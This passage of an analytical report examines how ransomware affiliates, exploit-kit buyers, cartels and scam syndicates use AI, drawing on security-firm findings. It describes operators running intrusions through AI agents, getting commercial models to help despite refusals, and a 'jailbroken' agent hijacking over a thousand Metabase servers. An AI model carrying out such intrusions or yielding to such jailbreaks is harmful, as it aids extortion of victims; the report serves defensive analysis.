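Some people in the exploit business expect AI to shorten the useful life of new exploits. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a flaw in heavily examined software is no longer a true zero-day, even if the software's maker doesn't know about it, because AI models are searching the same code and another party may find the flaw at any moment. She calls such a flaw a "half-day". An exploit for it still works, but a buyer has to assume that it will stop working sooner.

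d'Antoine expects a volatile market that could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few, rather than a simple fall in prices. Sellers may use AI to find more flaws, and some customers may decide that they can produce their own exploits. Both would push prices down. But exploits that expire quickly also need replacing more often, and a researcher who uses somebody else's AI model to find a flaw may reveal it by doing so.

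Her employer, the security firm Margin Research, has a stake in this market, where sellers benefit if customers believe that waiting is risky and that half-days are still worth buying. The argument about shelf life is still reasonable, because it follows from more people searching the same code, but it is a forecast, not a measurement of prices.

Shorter shelf lives for exploits would help defenders more against spies than against criminals. A spyware company would have to replace its exploit chains more often, which costs money. But the discarded exploits would reach the second-hand market sooner, so phone owners would have to update faster to stay protected.

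### What second-hand buyers still lack

The criminals who used Coruna had exploits that took years of expert work, without employing the experts. The group probably belongs at OC3 on RAND's scale, but the exploits look like the work of an institution at OC4 or above. A defender who judged the group by its staff and budget would have underestimated what it could do.

But it would also be wrong to treat the group as an OC4 attacker. When Apple fixes a flaw, a criminal who bought the exploit may have to wait for the next leak, while a well-staffed developer can look for a replacement. The presence of the developer's version on the criminals' own site shows that they also lacked the discipline of a good intelligence agency.

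The gap may narrow. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have advanced techniques from the kit that they can combine with newly discovered flaws. Their staff shortage is greatest in finding such flaws, and unrestricted AI could help them do that.

### How far updating protects

Prompt updating was enough to protect phones from the attacks that Google saw in 2025. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all the flaws by then. The criminals were attacking phones almost two years after iOS 17.3 came out. Coruna also stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode or the browser was in private mode.

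Coruna worked on iOS 17.2.1, which was the current version until 22 January 2024, so anyone who had the finished kit before that date could probably have broken into a fully updated iPhone. The patches protected people from those who got the kit second-hand, but not necessarily from its first owner.

People whose iPhones could not run a newer version of iOS may also have been vulnerable, even if they had installed every update available to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded an infection of an iPhone running iOS 15.8.5, a late release in a series that Apple kept updating for old phones.

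DarkSword, a newer kit, is a harder test. It exploits six flaws, three of them zero-days, and targets iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google has traced its use by surveillance customers and the same suspected Russian group back to November 2025. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed DarkSword in March 2026 and that within a week a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could adapt it. Coruna took ten months to reach criminals after it was first seen, while DarkSword became public about four months after its first known use, but two kits are too few to establish a trend.

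Criminals now deliver both kits through advertising. In one case, a DarkSword variant began infecting a phone as soon as an Instagram ad loaded. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that used more than 480 advertising domains between May and November 2026 and targeted people in over 47 countries. Its operators did not write the kits, but they built the advertising business around them, including software that credits each stolen wallet to the sales channel that brought in the victim.

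Leaked code from the operation includes a branch called GhostWave for phones already patched against DarkSword. It refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3. Apple had fixed all six DarkSword flaws by that release. The exploit file was missing from the leak, so nobody can tell from the code whether the exploit works. If it does, these criminals can also attack people who keep their phones updated.

Figures from iVerify give a rough idea of what managed updates achieve. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' phones and 0.7 per 1,000 in companies. About three quarters of all detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. iVerify credits the lower company rate to enforced patching, detection software and network controls. But iVerify sells detection software, and people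 who scan their phones may have unusual reasons to worry, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patching.

On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced that over the coming weeks it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update, even without signs of an attack, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). WhatsApp did not name the malware, but The Hacker News thinks it is likely Coruna and DarkSword. A defender with restricted AI can impose such a rule as easily as one with unrestricted AI, because the rule doesn't require AI that can write exploits. Restrictions would matter more against a working GhostWave, because Apple would first have to find the flaws it uses.

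## Ransomware groups that run intrusions with AI agents

The criminals who used Coruna depended on exploits built by others. Ransomware groups rarely need anything so scarce, because they usually get in with a stolen password or through a flaw the victim could already have patched. Between August and November 2026, researchers published evidence that attackers working with at least five ransomware groups had used AI agents for part of their work.

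### The core and its affiliates

Most large groups divide the work between a core and its affiliates. The core writes the encryptor (the program that locks victims' files) and runs a leak site, where it publishes the data of those who refuse to pay. The affiliates are contractors who carry out the intrusions with the core's tools and keep most of each ransom.

Leaked chats from one group, The Gentlemen, give a fairly clear picture of the group's core. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes an administrator who runs the infrastructure, builds the encryptor and manages the payouts. Unit 42's *No Manners Here* reports about 20 operators in the group, which has been active since at least July 2025 and probably began as an affiliate of Qilin, an older group.

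The Gentlemen let affiliates keep 90% of a ransom, compared with the usual 70% to 80%. On a $1 million ransom, the core group earns $100,000 instead of $200,000 to $300,000, so it needs two to three times as many paying victims to make the same money. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Gentlemen* (2026), affiliates also get infrastructure, other hacking tools, and versions of the encryptor for most systems a company is likely to run. The offer seems to have worked. According to Palmer's *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (2026), the group had 300 incidents in three months, more than any other group.

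Affiliates are not loyal. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* follows one affiliate through four groups in about three years. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another affiliate of The Gentlemen ran a separate leak site while extorting two dozen victims, to cheat the core group of its share.

Conti, a leading group until 2022, kept more of its people on salaries. Its internal chats were leaked in February 2022, after the group declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They suggest it had 60 to 100 employees, many of them paid $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Eighty people at $1,500 a month would cost about $1.4 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that Conti took at least $180 million from victims in 2021. The wage figure excludes the intruders'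 shares, but ordinary labour clearly cost Conti very little compared with what it earned.

Conti was short of skilled people, not money. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that it advertised jobs with demanding requirements, and infer that more staff would probably have meant more attacks. If so, an AI agent that can do a junior hacker's work is worth much more to such a group than the salary it saves.

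Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments totaled about $814 million in 2024, down from a record $1.25 billion in 2023. If affiliates kept 80% of the 2024 total, the groups' core teams split about $160 million. That would pay for many operations at RAND's OC3 level, which cost up to $1 million each, but the groups have little reason to spend that much on one victim when cheap attacks work.

### The server exposed in October 2026

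The most detailed record of AI agents at work comes from servers that criminals left open to the internet. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), published on 20 October, describes intrusions by affiliates of both groups. The security firm found seven of these servers. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they held AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 encryptor builds.

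The operator, probably a Russian speaker, broke into organisations and extorted them, and also supplied infrastructure to partners in other groups. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a person wrote a brief for each victim. An agent then carried out the intrusion through OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a language model write code and run commands, and the person reviewed every step. The operator used commercial models, which the report does not name, through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many developers' models.

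One server had logged 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, an average of 62 messages per session. SOCRadar estimates that the operation targeted 62 organisations, so there were about two sessions per target. Even if the operator read every message, that is little human attention for an attempt to break into a company. The attackers did not necessarily get into all 62 organisations.

The agent also kept a knowledge base of victims, stolen passwords and progress. Once inside a network, the attackers mapped it, tried to take over its administrator accounts, collected more passwords, and copied files, starting with those from the finance, personnel, legal and executive departments.

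They got in mostly through internet-facing systems, such as remote-access gateways and remote-support software. The operator's records list seven known flaws but show attacks using only three. The other four either had exploits that were ready or in development, or were only mentioned. Much of the damage then came from reused passwords. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access gateway, the servers, the backups and the security software's control panel.

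A criminal may choose to approve every step partly for quality control, even though required approval is one of the limits that hold a restricted defender back. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) describes JadePuffer, a campaign that a language model ran by itself. The campaign lost the data it had encrypted, according to *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026). A gang that can't return files will find it harder to persuade the next victim to pay. Waiting for approval also does less harm to an attacker than to a defender, because the attacker chooses when to act and can leave a session idle overnight, while the defender may need an answer at once.

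Operators in this case and in Aur0ra's sometimes got commercial models to help despite refusals much like those honest defenders run into, so they did not have fully unrestricted AI. They could have run an open-weight model on their own machines, and such models trail the best commercial ones by only some months. They put up with refusals instead, which suggests that they cared more about a model's ability or convenience than about avoiding refusals. A group with a frontier model and no refusals might do better than the groups in any of the cases so far.

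### Rhysida, Aur0ra and 3AM

Marchive (2026) reports in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* that a growing number of ransomware brands have affiliates who use AI. In three further cases, investigators have described in some detail how the attackers divided the work between people and AI.

| Group | What the AI did | What people did | Models | How the attackers got in or spread |
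| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INC and The Gentlemen | Carried out intrusions and tracked victims and passwords | Wrote a brief for each victim and reviewed every step | Commercial, unnamed | Unpatched remote-access systems, reused passwords |
| Rhysida | Scouted targets, helped with tools, kept notes between sessions | Chose targets and approved sensitive actions | Unnamed | Leaked and default passwords, one unpatched application |
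| Aur0ra | Mapped networks, hunted for passwords, moved between machines | Broke in and deployed the ransomware | Cursor's Composer and models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot | Stolen logins or another existing way in |
| 3AM | Probably rewrote and retried failed commands | Probably chose each new task | Unknown | Ordinary Windows tools, new links between schools' networks |

The Rhysida affiliate also left a server open, and the security firm CloudSEK examined it. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes how the operator dealt with the agent's lack of memory between sessions. Handover files in Russian gave each new session the details of each target, the access the operator already had, and the rules the agent had to follow. One rule forbade the agent to test stolen passwords without permission.

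All the break-ins that CloudSEK could confirm used ordinary methods. Passwords from old leaks still worked on remote-access gateways that required nothing else to log in. A forestry company had left the default administrator password on an internal system. The worst damage came through an unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis program that companies typically connect to their databases. The operator forged an administrator's login to Metabase, which made it possible to query every connected database, and took identity, tax and bank records from an Asian logistics company.

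In the Aur0ra case, the agents started later in the attack. The security firm Sophos recovered traces from Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, in late August. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the attackers gave the agents working logins, targets and objectives. The agents then searched shared folders, documents and backups for more passwords, and moved through the networks with little further direction. In some networks they gained domain administrator access, which amounts to control of the company's Windows accounts and computers. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

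The attackers used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and added others later. Sophos thinks the change may reflect a move from building tools to carrying out intrusions. A restriction by any one developer would probably not have stopped them for long.

The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) also reports that the agent took over only after the attackers had supplied credentials or an existing route in. The Aur0ra case is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out the middle of an intrusion, but it doesn't show whether they can start one.

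3AM is the least certain of the four cases. An affiliate broke into a group of British schools, and Bitdefender's investigators never saw the attacker's machine. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, infers the use of AI from timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it after 41 seconds, changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, and completely rewrote it for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Across nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of the size of the change, while moving to a new task took minutes.

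Baciu takes this to mean that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Some commands also used a port and a login method that did not match the manual for the school's backup software, a mistake typical of a model working from memory. This evidence seems persuasive, but it can't show which model the attacker used or whether the attacker was pasting commands back and forth by hand.

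Apart from the encryptor and a few public hacking tools, the attacker used programs that come with Windows. The AI may have helped most with the links between schools. Each school had its own directory of accounts, and the attacker set up "trusts" that let accounts from one directory log on in another. Setting up a trust takes several steps on both sides and fails if one detail is wrong, so patience matters more than skill. New trusts are rare and easy to set an alert for, Baciu notes, but someone still has to be there to read the alert.

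### What victims believe

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* seems to show that these four cases are typical. It covers a survey by the security firm Semperis of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, 84% of whom reported that criminals had used AI in ransomware attacks on them.

But the 84% is better evidence of what victims believe than of what attackers do, because victims usually can't know whether attackers used AI. They see only what happened on their own network, and Bitdefender's specialists, with the same kind of evidence, had to argue from gaps of a few seconds. SOCRadar and CloudSEK were much surer because they had the attackers' files. A well-written fraudulent email may lead a victim to suspect AI, and it is also more comfortable to blame AI than a reused password.

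The same goes for an earlier survey, reported in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026). Surveys that include only victims also can't show whether AI raises an attacker's chance of success, because they leave out everyone who fought the attackers off.

Respondents are more reliable about what their own organisations did. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the Semperis survey, 59% paid a ransom, some because they could not get the attackers out, and 69% suffered more than one successful attack within a year. Companies in a hurry to reopen may restore their systems before finding out how the intruders got in. Attackers had also threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37% of the organisations, and better security software does little to relieve that kind of pressure.

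### Why slow patchers may lose even if the leaders hold

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate over whether AI favours attack or defence overlooks most organisations. They start from a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which a system contains a finite number of flaws. If both sides invest little, an attacker will probably find a flaw that the defender has missed, but if both invest heavily, the defender can find and fix nearly all of them. More investment on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

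Defenders reach the later stage only if they invest. Murphy and Stone call companies that do so "leading-edge organizations". Google, for example, looks for flaws in its own software and in other companies'. "Trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a code or a device as well as a password.

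Such companies have survived largely because attackers did not bother with them. In the simplest version of this reasoning, an attack is worth launching if

p × R > C

where p is the chance that the attack ends in a payment, R is what the attacker would earn from the payment, and C is the cost of the attack. Suppose a small firm might yield $50,000 and the chance of getting it is 2%. The attack is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $3,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody will try it. If an agent brings the cost down to $300, the firm becomes a target, although its defences are no worse than before.

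Murphy and Stone add that many attacks that would be profitable have never happened because trained attackers are scarce, and that fear of prison deters some of the people who could carry them out. They expect AI to remove much of the labour shortage. They also expect it to produce working exploits sooner, so a slow company that matched today's best patching times might still patch too late. Most such companies will spend more only after an attack has hurt them.

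The cases support the first part of this argument, about cost, quite well, though the strongest support comes from outside the ransomware groups. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) describes an operator whose AI agent took over 1,093 Metabase servers in four weeks, through the same flaw that the Rhysida affiliate exploited. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers*, the operator worked alone, needed no zero-days, and had a recorded model bill of about $27. That is roughly two and a half cents per server, excluding the operator's time and equipment. Hijacking a server does not by itself produce a ransom, but the cost of trying one more victim had clearly become tiny.

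The agent had targeted 19,979 servers, so about 5.5% of its attempts succeeded. A company with good security would probably have been among the other 94.5%, though some of those servers may have escaped for reasons unrelated to patching. Each success cost two and a half cents, so the low success rate hardly mattered to the attacker. The victims included a French local government body and a United Nations office in Kenya. The flaw had been on the US government's public list of exploited flaws since 11 August.

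Evidence for faster exploits is weaker. Two of the three flaws that the INC and Gentlemen operator exploited have identifiers from 2026, so the attacks came within months of the flaws being registered. Murphy and Stone would predict this, but skilled people have long been able to work that fast without AI.

It is also unclear whether the expected surge of attacks on smaller companies has begun. Takeda (2026), in *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026*, found that smaller firms made up 80% of Japan's victims, but that incidents had risen by only 4.7% in a year. But IntelFusions reported in November that ransomware had reached a record high, with small gangs claiming most of the victims. Both figures are weak evidence, because Japan may not be typical and counts from leak sites depend on what criminals choose to publish.

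The cases provide little evidence about whether the leading organisations can hold out against these attackers, because the exposed servers contain plenty about victims and very little about well-defended companies that the attackers tried once and gave up on.

### Where the attacks failed

Most of the Rhysida affiliate's attempts failed. The operator scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for a flaw in the Confluence collaboration software without a confirmed hit. The operator never found a real target for another exploit, and several rounds of guessing common passwords produced no working login. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* lists the same three ways in as IntelFusions: leaked passwords, default passwords and unpatched applications. An agent makes failed attempts less laborious, but it did not give this operator a new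 way into a well-maintained system.

Two-factor authentication stopped at least one attempt. In early October the Rhysida affiliate tried to log in to a Brazilian state court with an employee's password, and the court's gateway required a second factor. But Rhysida listed the court as a victim in November, and the court confirmed that files had leaked. CloudSEK has high confidence that this operator was the most likely source of the breach, so the second factor may only have led the attacker to look for another way in.

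Security products caught some of the attackers' tools. The logs of the INC and Gentlemen operator show mixed results against the detection software installed on company computers. One Aur0ra operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find something less noisy, which suggests the operator worried about being detected. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to develop malware that detection software would miss. Sophos discovered the project because files from it set off alerts. Sophos sells detection software and reports what it catches, so its reports don't show how many attackers evaded it.

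A successful intrusion may not earn a ransom. Vali Cyber reports that one Aur0ra affiliate compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries, and that only four later appeared on the leak site. Some of the others may have paid quietly, and the rest may have removed the intruders or had nothing worth stealing.

The evidence also over-represents careless attackers, because investigators learned the most from people who could not secure their own servers. A more careful group might fail less often and would certainly be harder to study.

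In these attacks, limits on the defenders' AI made little difference to how the attackers got in. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* says that defending against The Gentlemen requires no exotic tools, and lists quick patching, stronger logins, divided networks and offline backups. A trailing-edge organisation that does all of this seems to have a reasonable chance against the affiliates in these four cases, but one that does none of it can lose to a lone operator well below OC3.

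Requiring human approval could matter more once an attacker is inside the network. Sophos says existing controls still work but success depends on a quick response. An attacker who retries every minute or so, as in the schools case, can make dozens of attempts while a defender's AI waits for permission to disconnect a computer. A company could reduce the problem by approving a few reversible actions in advance, such as cutting one machine off from the network. Its AI would still need permission for anything larger.

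### Takedowns and what followed

Police have sometimes badly damaged individual groups. In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers and website of LockBit, then the best-known ransomware group. LockBit had a new site within days, but Chainalysis estimated that payments to it fell by about four-fifths in the second half of the year. Total ransom payments fell in 2024, partly because of LockBit's decline and partly because another large group, BlackCat, closed after cheating an affiliate.

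The affiliates were harder to stop. The affiliate that Silent Push tracked had worked with LockBit and later worked with The Gentlemen. Affiliates can easily take their skills, stolen passwords and AI agents to a new group, and a core group that offers them 90% of the ransom will recruit them quickly. A takedown therefore removes a brand, some infrastructure and probably some trust, but leaves most of the people who carry out the intrusions free.

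Leaks have had similar results. Conti closed within months of its leak, and its members spread to other groups, reportedly including Black Basta. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) finds that The Gentlemen worked from Black Basta's playbook. It attributes to them about 10% of the world's ransomware victims in 2026 up to May, when their own chats leaked. The group rebuilt and kept operating, according to Blackpoint Cyber.

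AI agents could make arrests harder or easier. Murphy and Stone note that investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as a style of writing exploits or a reused piece of malware, and a model that writes the code may hide some of these habits. But agents also need written instructions and keep long logs, which can hold clues to who runs them. The Aur0ra operators' logs contained typing slips in Cyrillic, which helped Sophos conclude that the operators were probably Russian speakers. This is of limited use to the police if the operators stay in a country that won't extradite them.

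## Drug cartels and scam syndicates: large funds, little in-house expertise

Ransomware groups have people who can break into computers. Drug cartels and the syndicates that run Southeast Asia's scam compounds earn much more, but most of their people smuggle, guard, recruit or talk to victims. In the best-documented cases, they paid outsiders for the technical work.

### The hacker in Mexico City

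In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, former boss of the Sinaloa cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an agent that it had hired a hacker who offered "a menu of services" for exploiting phones and other devices. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which examined how well the bureau protects its people from being tracked, made the account public in June 2025.

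The hacker watched who went in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out people of interest to the cartel, including an FBI assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location, and used the city's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI's case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

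The public version of the audit gives no names, price or number of deaths, and CNN's Lyngaas, in *Mexican drug cartel used hacker to track FBI official*, dates the hiring to "2018 or earlier". How much hacking the job took is also unclear. In one passage the auditors write that the hacker used the phone number to get call and location data, which a corrupt phone company employee might have been able to look up. In another they write that the hacker compromised the phone itself. They don't explain how the hacker got access to the cameras, and bribing a camera operator might have worked as well as an exploit.

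Whatever the method, the cartel only had to buy information, because it already had people who could threaten and kill. A lone hacker could have sold the same data but would have struggled to stop a witness from testifying. The cartel did not need its own surveillance network either. Schneier comments in *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel* that whoever builds a surveillance system cannot control who uses it.

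The FBI calls this kind of tracking "ubiquitous technical surveillance". It covers camera images, phone signals, payments, travel records and online activity. In December 2022 the inspector general warned the bureau that its response was "disjointed and inconsistent". The director then rated the problem a top-tier risk, and a group of senior officials set out to list the vulnerabilities in every division. In January 2024 the auditors received the group's record of that work, a single page that covered three of six categories and contained no analysis. The FBI later told them the page was only an outline.

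The bureau's counterintelligence division had already studied in far more detail how surveillance could expose a typical case, but the office leading the new group did not hear of that work until the auditors asked. The FBI also had no clear line of authority for responding to incidents. Its employees had to take a 45-minute awareness course, while the advanced courses were optional and had few places. The FBI neither accepted nor rejected the auditors' four recommendations, but said it would take corrective action.

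These are management failures that a better AI would not have fixed. AI might help find the trail an officer leaves before an enemy does, but a restricted defender could be at a disadvantage because a model may refuse to work out from phone records and camera footage whom a named official has been meeting, even for a security officer. The FBI could probably get an exception, but a lawyer trying to protect a witness might not.

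### The Prince Group

Scam syndicates spend their money on labour and equipment in bulk. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, founder of a Cambodian conglomerate called the Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They also asked a court to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, in what the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls the department's largest forfeiture action ever. No court has yet tested the prosecutors' account. Chen denies the charges, and *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group* (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026) reports that the company also rejects the allegations.

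According to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), the group built and ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia, where trafficked workers carried out "pig-butchering" scams under threat of violence. In such a scam, a worker writes to a stranger, often pretending to have the wrong number, and builds trust over days, weeks or months. The victim then puts money into a fake investment site that shows growing profits. The scammers may pay out small withdrawals at first, but they demand invented taxes and fees for larger ones, then disappear.

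Little of this takes technical skill, and the group allegedly bought much of what it lacked. In about 2018 an associate helped buy millions of phone numbers and account passwords from an illegal online market. Two facilities held 1,250 phones that controlled 76,000 social media accounts. Professional launderers exchanged stolen cryptocurrency for cash, then used the cash to buy clean coins. A network in Brooklyn moved more than $18 million from over 250 victims in about 15 months.

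One of Chen's associates boasted in 2022 that the group had been earning over $30 million a day in 2018. That is probably an exaggeration, since it would be about $11 billion a year, close to the complaint's lowest estimate for Cambodia's entire scam industry ($12.5 billion). But even at a hundredth of that rate, the group could have covered RAND's $10 million ceiling for an OC4 operation in about five weeks, so if it never mounted one, lack of money was not the reason.

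The loss of its bitcoin may be the best evidence that the group lacked expertise. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that in December 2020 somebody took the coins, then worth $3.5 billion, from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business that prosecutors say Chen used for laundering. Almost five years later the US government revealed that it had the coins, but it has not explained how it got them.

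Caixin Global (2025) reports that China's cybersecurity agency accuses American state hackers of the theft and blames a weak method of generating private keys. A private key is a secret number that lets whoever holds it move the coins. If a program picks its keys from too small a range, an outsider can try them all. Ari Redbord, global head of policy at the research firm TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that it remains unclear whether the cause was a hack, an internal theft or a government operation. If the agency is right about the keys, an organisation with billions of dollars lost a fortune through a mistake that one competent cryptographer could have prevented. Prosecutors allege that the scams continued until 2025, so the loss apparently did not put the organisation out of business.

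### Losses and the use of AI

UNODC (2024), the UN's drugs and crime office, estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026). The UN report, as quoted by Singapore's Tabla, attributes the increase to "the dramatic scaling of this criminal economy". The newer estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of at least $50 billion. Neither estimate includes losses elsewhere. UN News (2026) puts American losses to scam operations in the region at $10 billion in 2024.

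It is much less clear how much of this increase is due to AI. Koroleva reports that UNODC has documented criminals using generative AI, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of a person) and automated fraud. This shows that some groups use these tools, but not how much they earn with them. UNODC's 2024 finding that mentions of deepfake content had risen by more than 600% is weaker evidence, because people can mention or advertise a tool without using it successfully.

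In February 2026, senior Interpol officials told Bloomberg that cheap AI tools help scam centres reach more victims quickly and keep operating despite crackdowns (The Star, *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*, 2026). The officials see more cases than almost anyone, so their view deserves some weight, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The Sinaloa case happened before AI agents could do such work, so it provides no evidence on this point. Any conclusion about cartels and AI is therefore more speculative than one about scam syndicates.

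### Territory, bribes and force

Unlike most hackers, who have to hide from the police, the Prince Group allegedly paid them. Prosecutors say its executives bribed officials for advance warning of raids, and that Chen kept a ledger recording hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases. One entry was for a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior official of a foreign government. Another official, for whom Chen had bought luxury watches, helped him get a diplomatic passport. An associate told a Chinese police official to have local officers rob other businesses and then offer them the group's protection.

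Legal cover is one thing that separates OC4 from OC3 on RAND's scale, and a rich syndicate can evidently buy some. But bought cover is less dependable than a state's own. Cambodia, for example, extradited Chen to China in January 2026.

An AI defender can do little about an official who sells the date of a raid. It might spot unexplained payments, but somebody honest still has to act on them. An unrestricted AI would face the same problem.

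Territory lets the syndicates house thousands of workers and move elsewhere if one place becomes unsafe. After crackdowns near land borders, operators moved to more remote locations, and some switched to the satellite internet service Starlink when governments cut their internet lines, according to The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025). A satellite company could look for unusual clusters of terminals and disconnect them without using an AI with dangerous abilities, though it would need to avoid cutting off remote villages.

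Scam syndicates get their labour through coercion. The complaint describes Chen approving the beating of someone who had "caused trouble" at a compound, but instructing that the person not be "beaten to death". Workers held by force can't easily resign or go to the police, but unlike an AI system, they could become witnesses if they escape.

Cartels use force against the defenders themselves. Mexican cartels kill witnesses, and for several years they have dropped explosives from cheap commercial drones on soldiers, police and rivals. Anyone can buy such a drone, and a practised pilot can fly it without AI. AI could help a defender detect a drone and jam its signal. But a drone may arrive within seconds, so requiring a person to approve each response could do more harm here than in a computer network. The requirement would do less harm if commanders could approve jamming in advance and still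 decide themselves whether to shoot.

Defenders have a better chance when a syndicate has to use other people's systems. A social media company could look for dozens of accounts on one phone, and a bank could look for strangers across the country wiring their savings to the same small company in Queens. Sometimes this hardly takes AI. Prosecutors say that FTI, an alleged front company, told its American bank to expect about $2 million a month in deposits, then took in about $28 million in February 2019. A simple rule comparing the two numbers would have flagged the account. The bank later settled with regulators over alleged failures to monitor transactions. Even perfect detection may not recover the money once it reaches an exchange that ignores American legal requests, as one Chinese exchange in the case does.

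### Whether AI agents replace the missing experts

RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, argues that ready-made AI tools let people with limited technical expertise carry out complex attacks. A UNODC analyst made a similar argument about criminal networks in 2024, according to JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024). Neither tested the claim, but it has some support from RAND's exercises, where AI agents quickly solved problems that had defeated almost every novice. If a lack of expertise was all that held these groups back, they should become much more dangerous soon.

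But cartels and scam syndicates could already hire experts. The Sinaloa cartel found its hacker without AI, and some criminals have obtained government-grade spyware second-hand. UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute, describes syndicates that now sell fraud tools as a service. If these groups can afford almost anything and still attack so crudely, they must either lack something that is hard to buy or have little reason to attack in other ways while fraud is so profitable.

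Trust is probably part of it. A hired hacker learns whom the cartel is watching and may tell the police. The FBI learned of the Mexico City operation from someone connected to the cartel. An AI agent running on the cartel's own computers would not inform on it, although its logs might give the police evidence. Judgement is another part. A boss who can't tell a good engineer from a bad one may also fail to notice that an AI has set up the group's wallets badly. A strong model could check for weak keys, but only if somebody thought to ask it to.

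AI agents would therefore remove only part of the limit. They could help most with work like the tracking in Mexico City, which takes many hours of watching and comparing. A cartel that could follow one official with a hired hacker might follow everyone who leaves the embassy if AI agents did the watching. The cartel would still need access to the phone records and cameras, so protecting both would become more important.

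For scam syndicates, AI could replace labour as well as experts. The complaint cites estimates of more than 350,000 workers in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar and annual revenue of $50 billion to $75 billion, or very roughly $140,000 to $210,000 per worker. If a model could do the job, the syndicates would not need to traffic, house and guard people. Police would then have fewer compounds to raid and fewer freed workers to question.

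This does not seem to have happened yet. In June 2026 the US Treasury Department still described scam operators seeking recruits with English skills to target Americans. Koroleva reports that advertisements linked to the industry have also sought speakers of German, Polish, Norwegian and several other European languages. Language models write all of these well, so the syndicates must still want people for work the models don't do for them, perhaps live calls or the final effort to persuade a victim to pay.

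## North Korea: a small state that steals money and places workers inside companies

North Korea trains its own hackers, while cartels and scam syndicates buy much of their technical skill. It can pay its hackers for months without results, and it keeps many of them where no foreign police force can arrest them. The FBI blames the country for the two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record, from the exchanges Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026. North Korean programmers also take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and some of them steal from their employers.

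### Staff, budget and income

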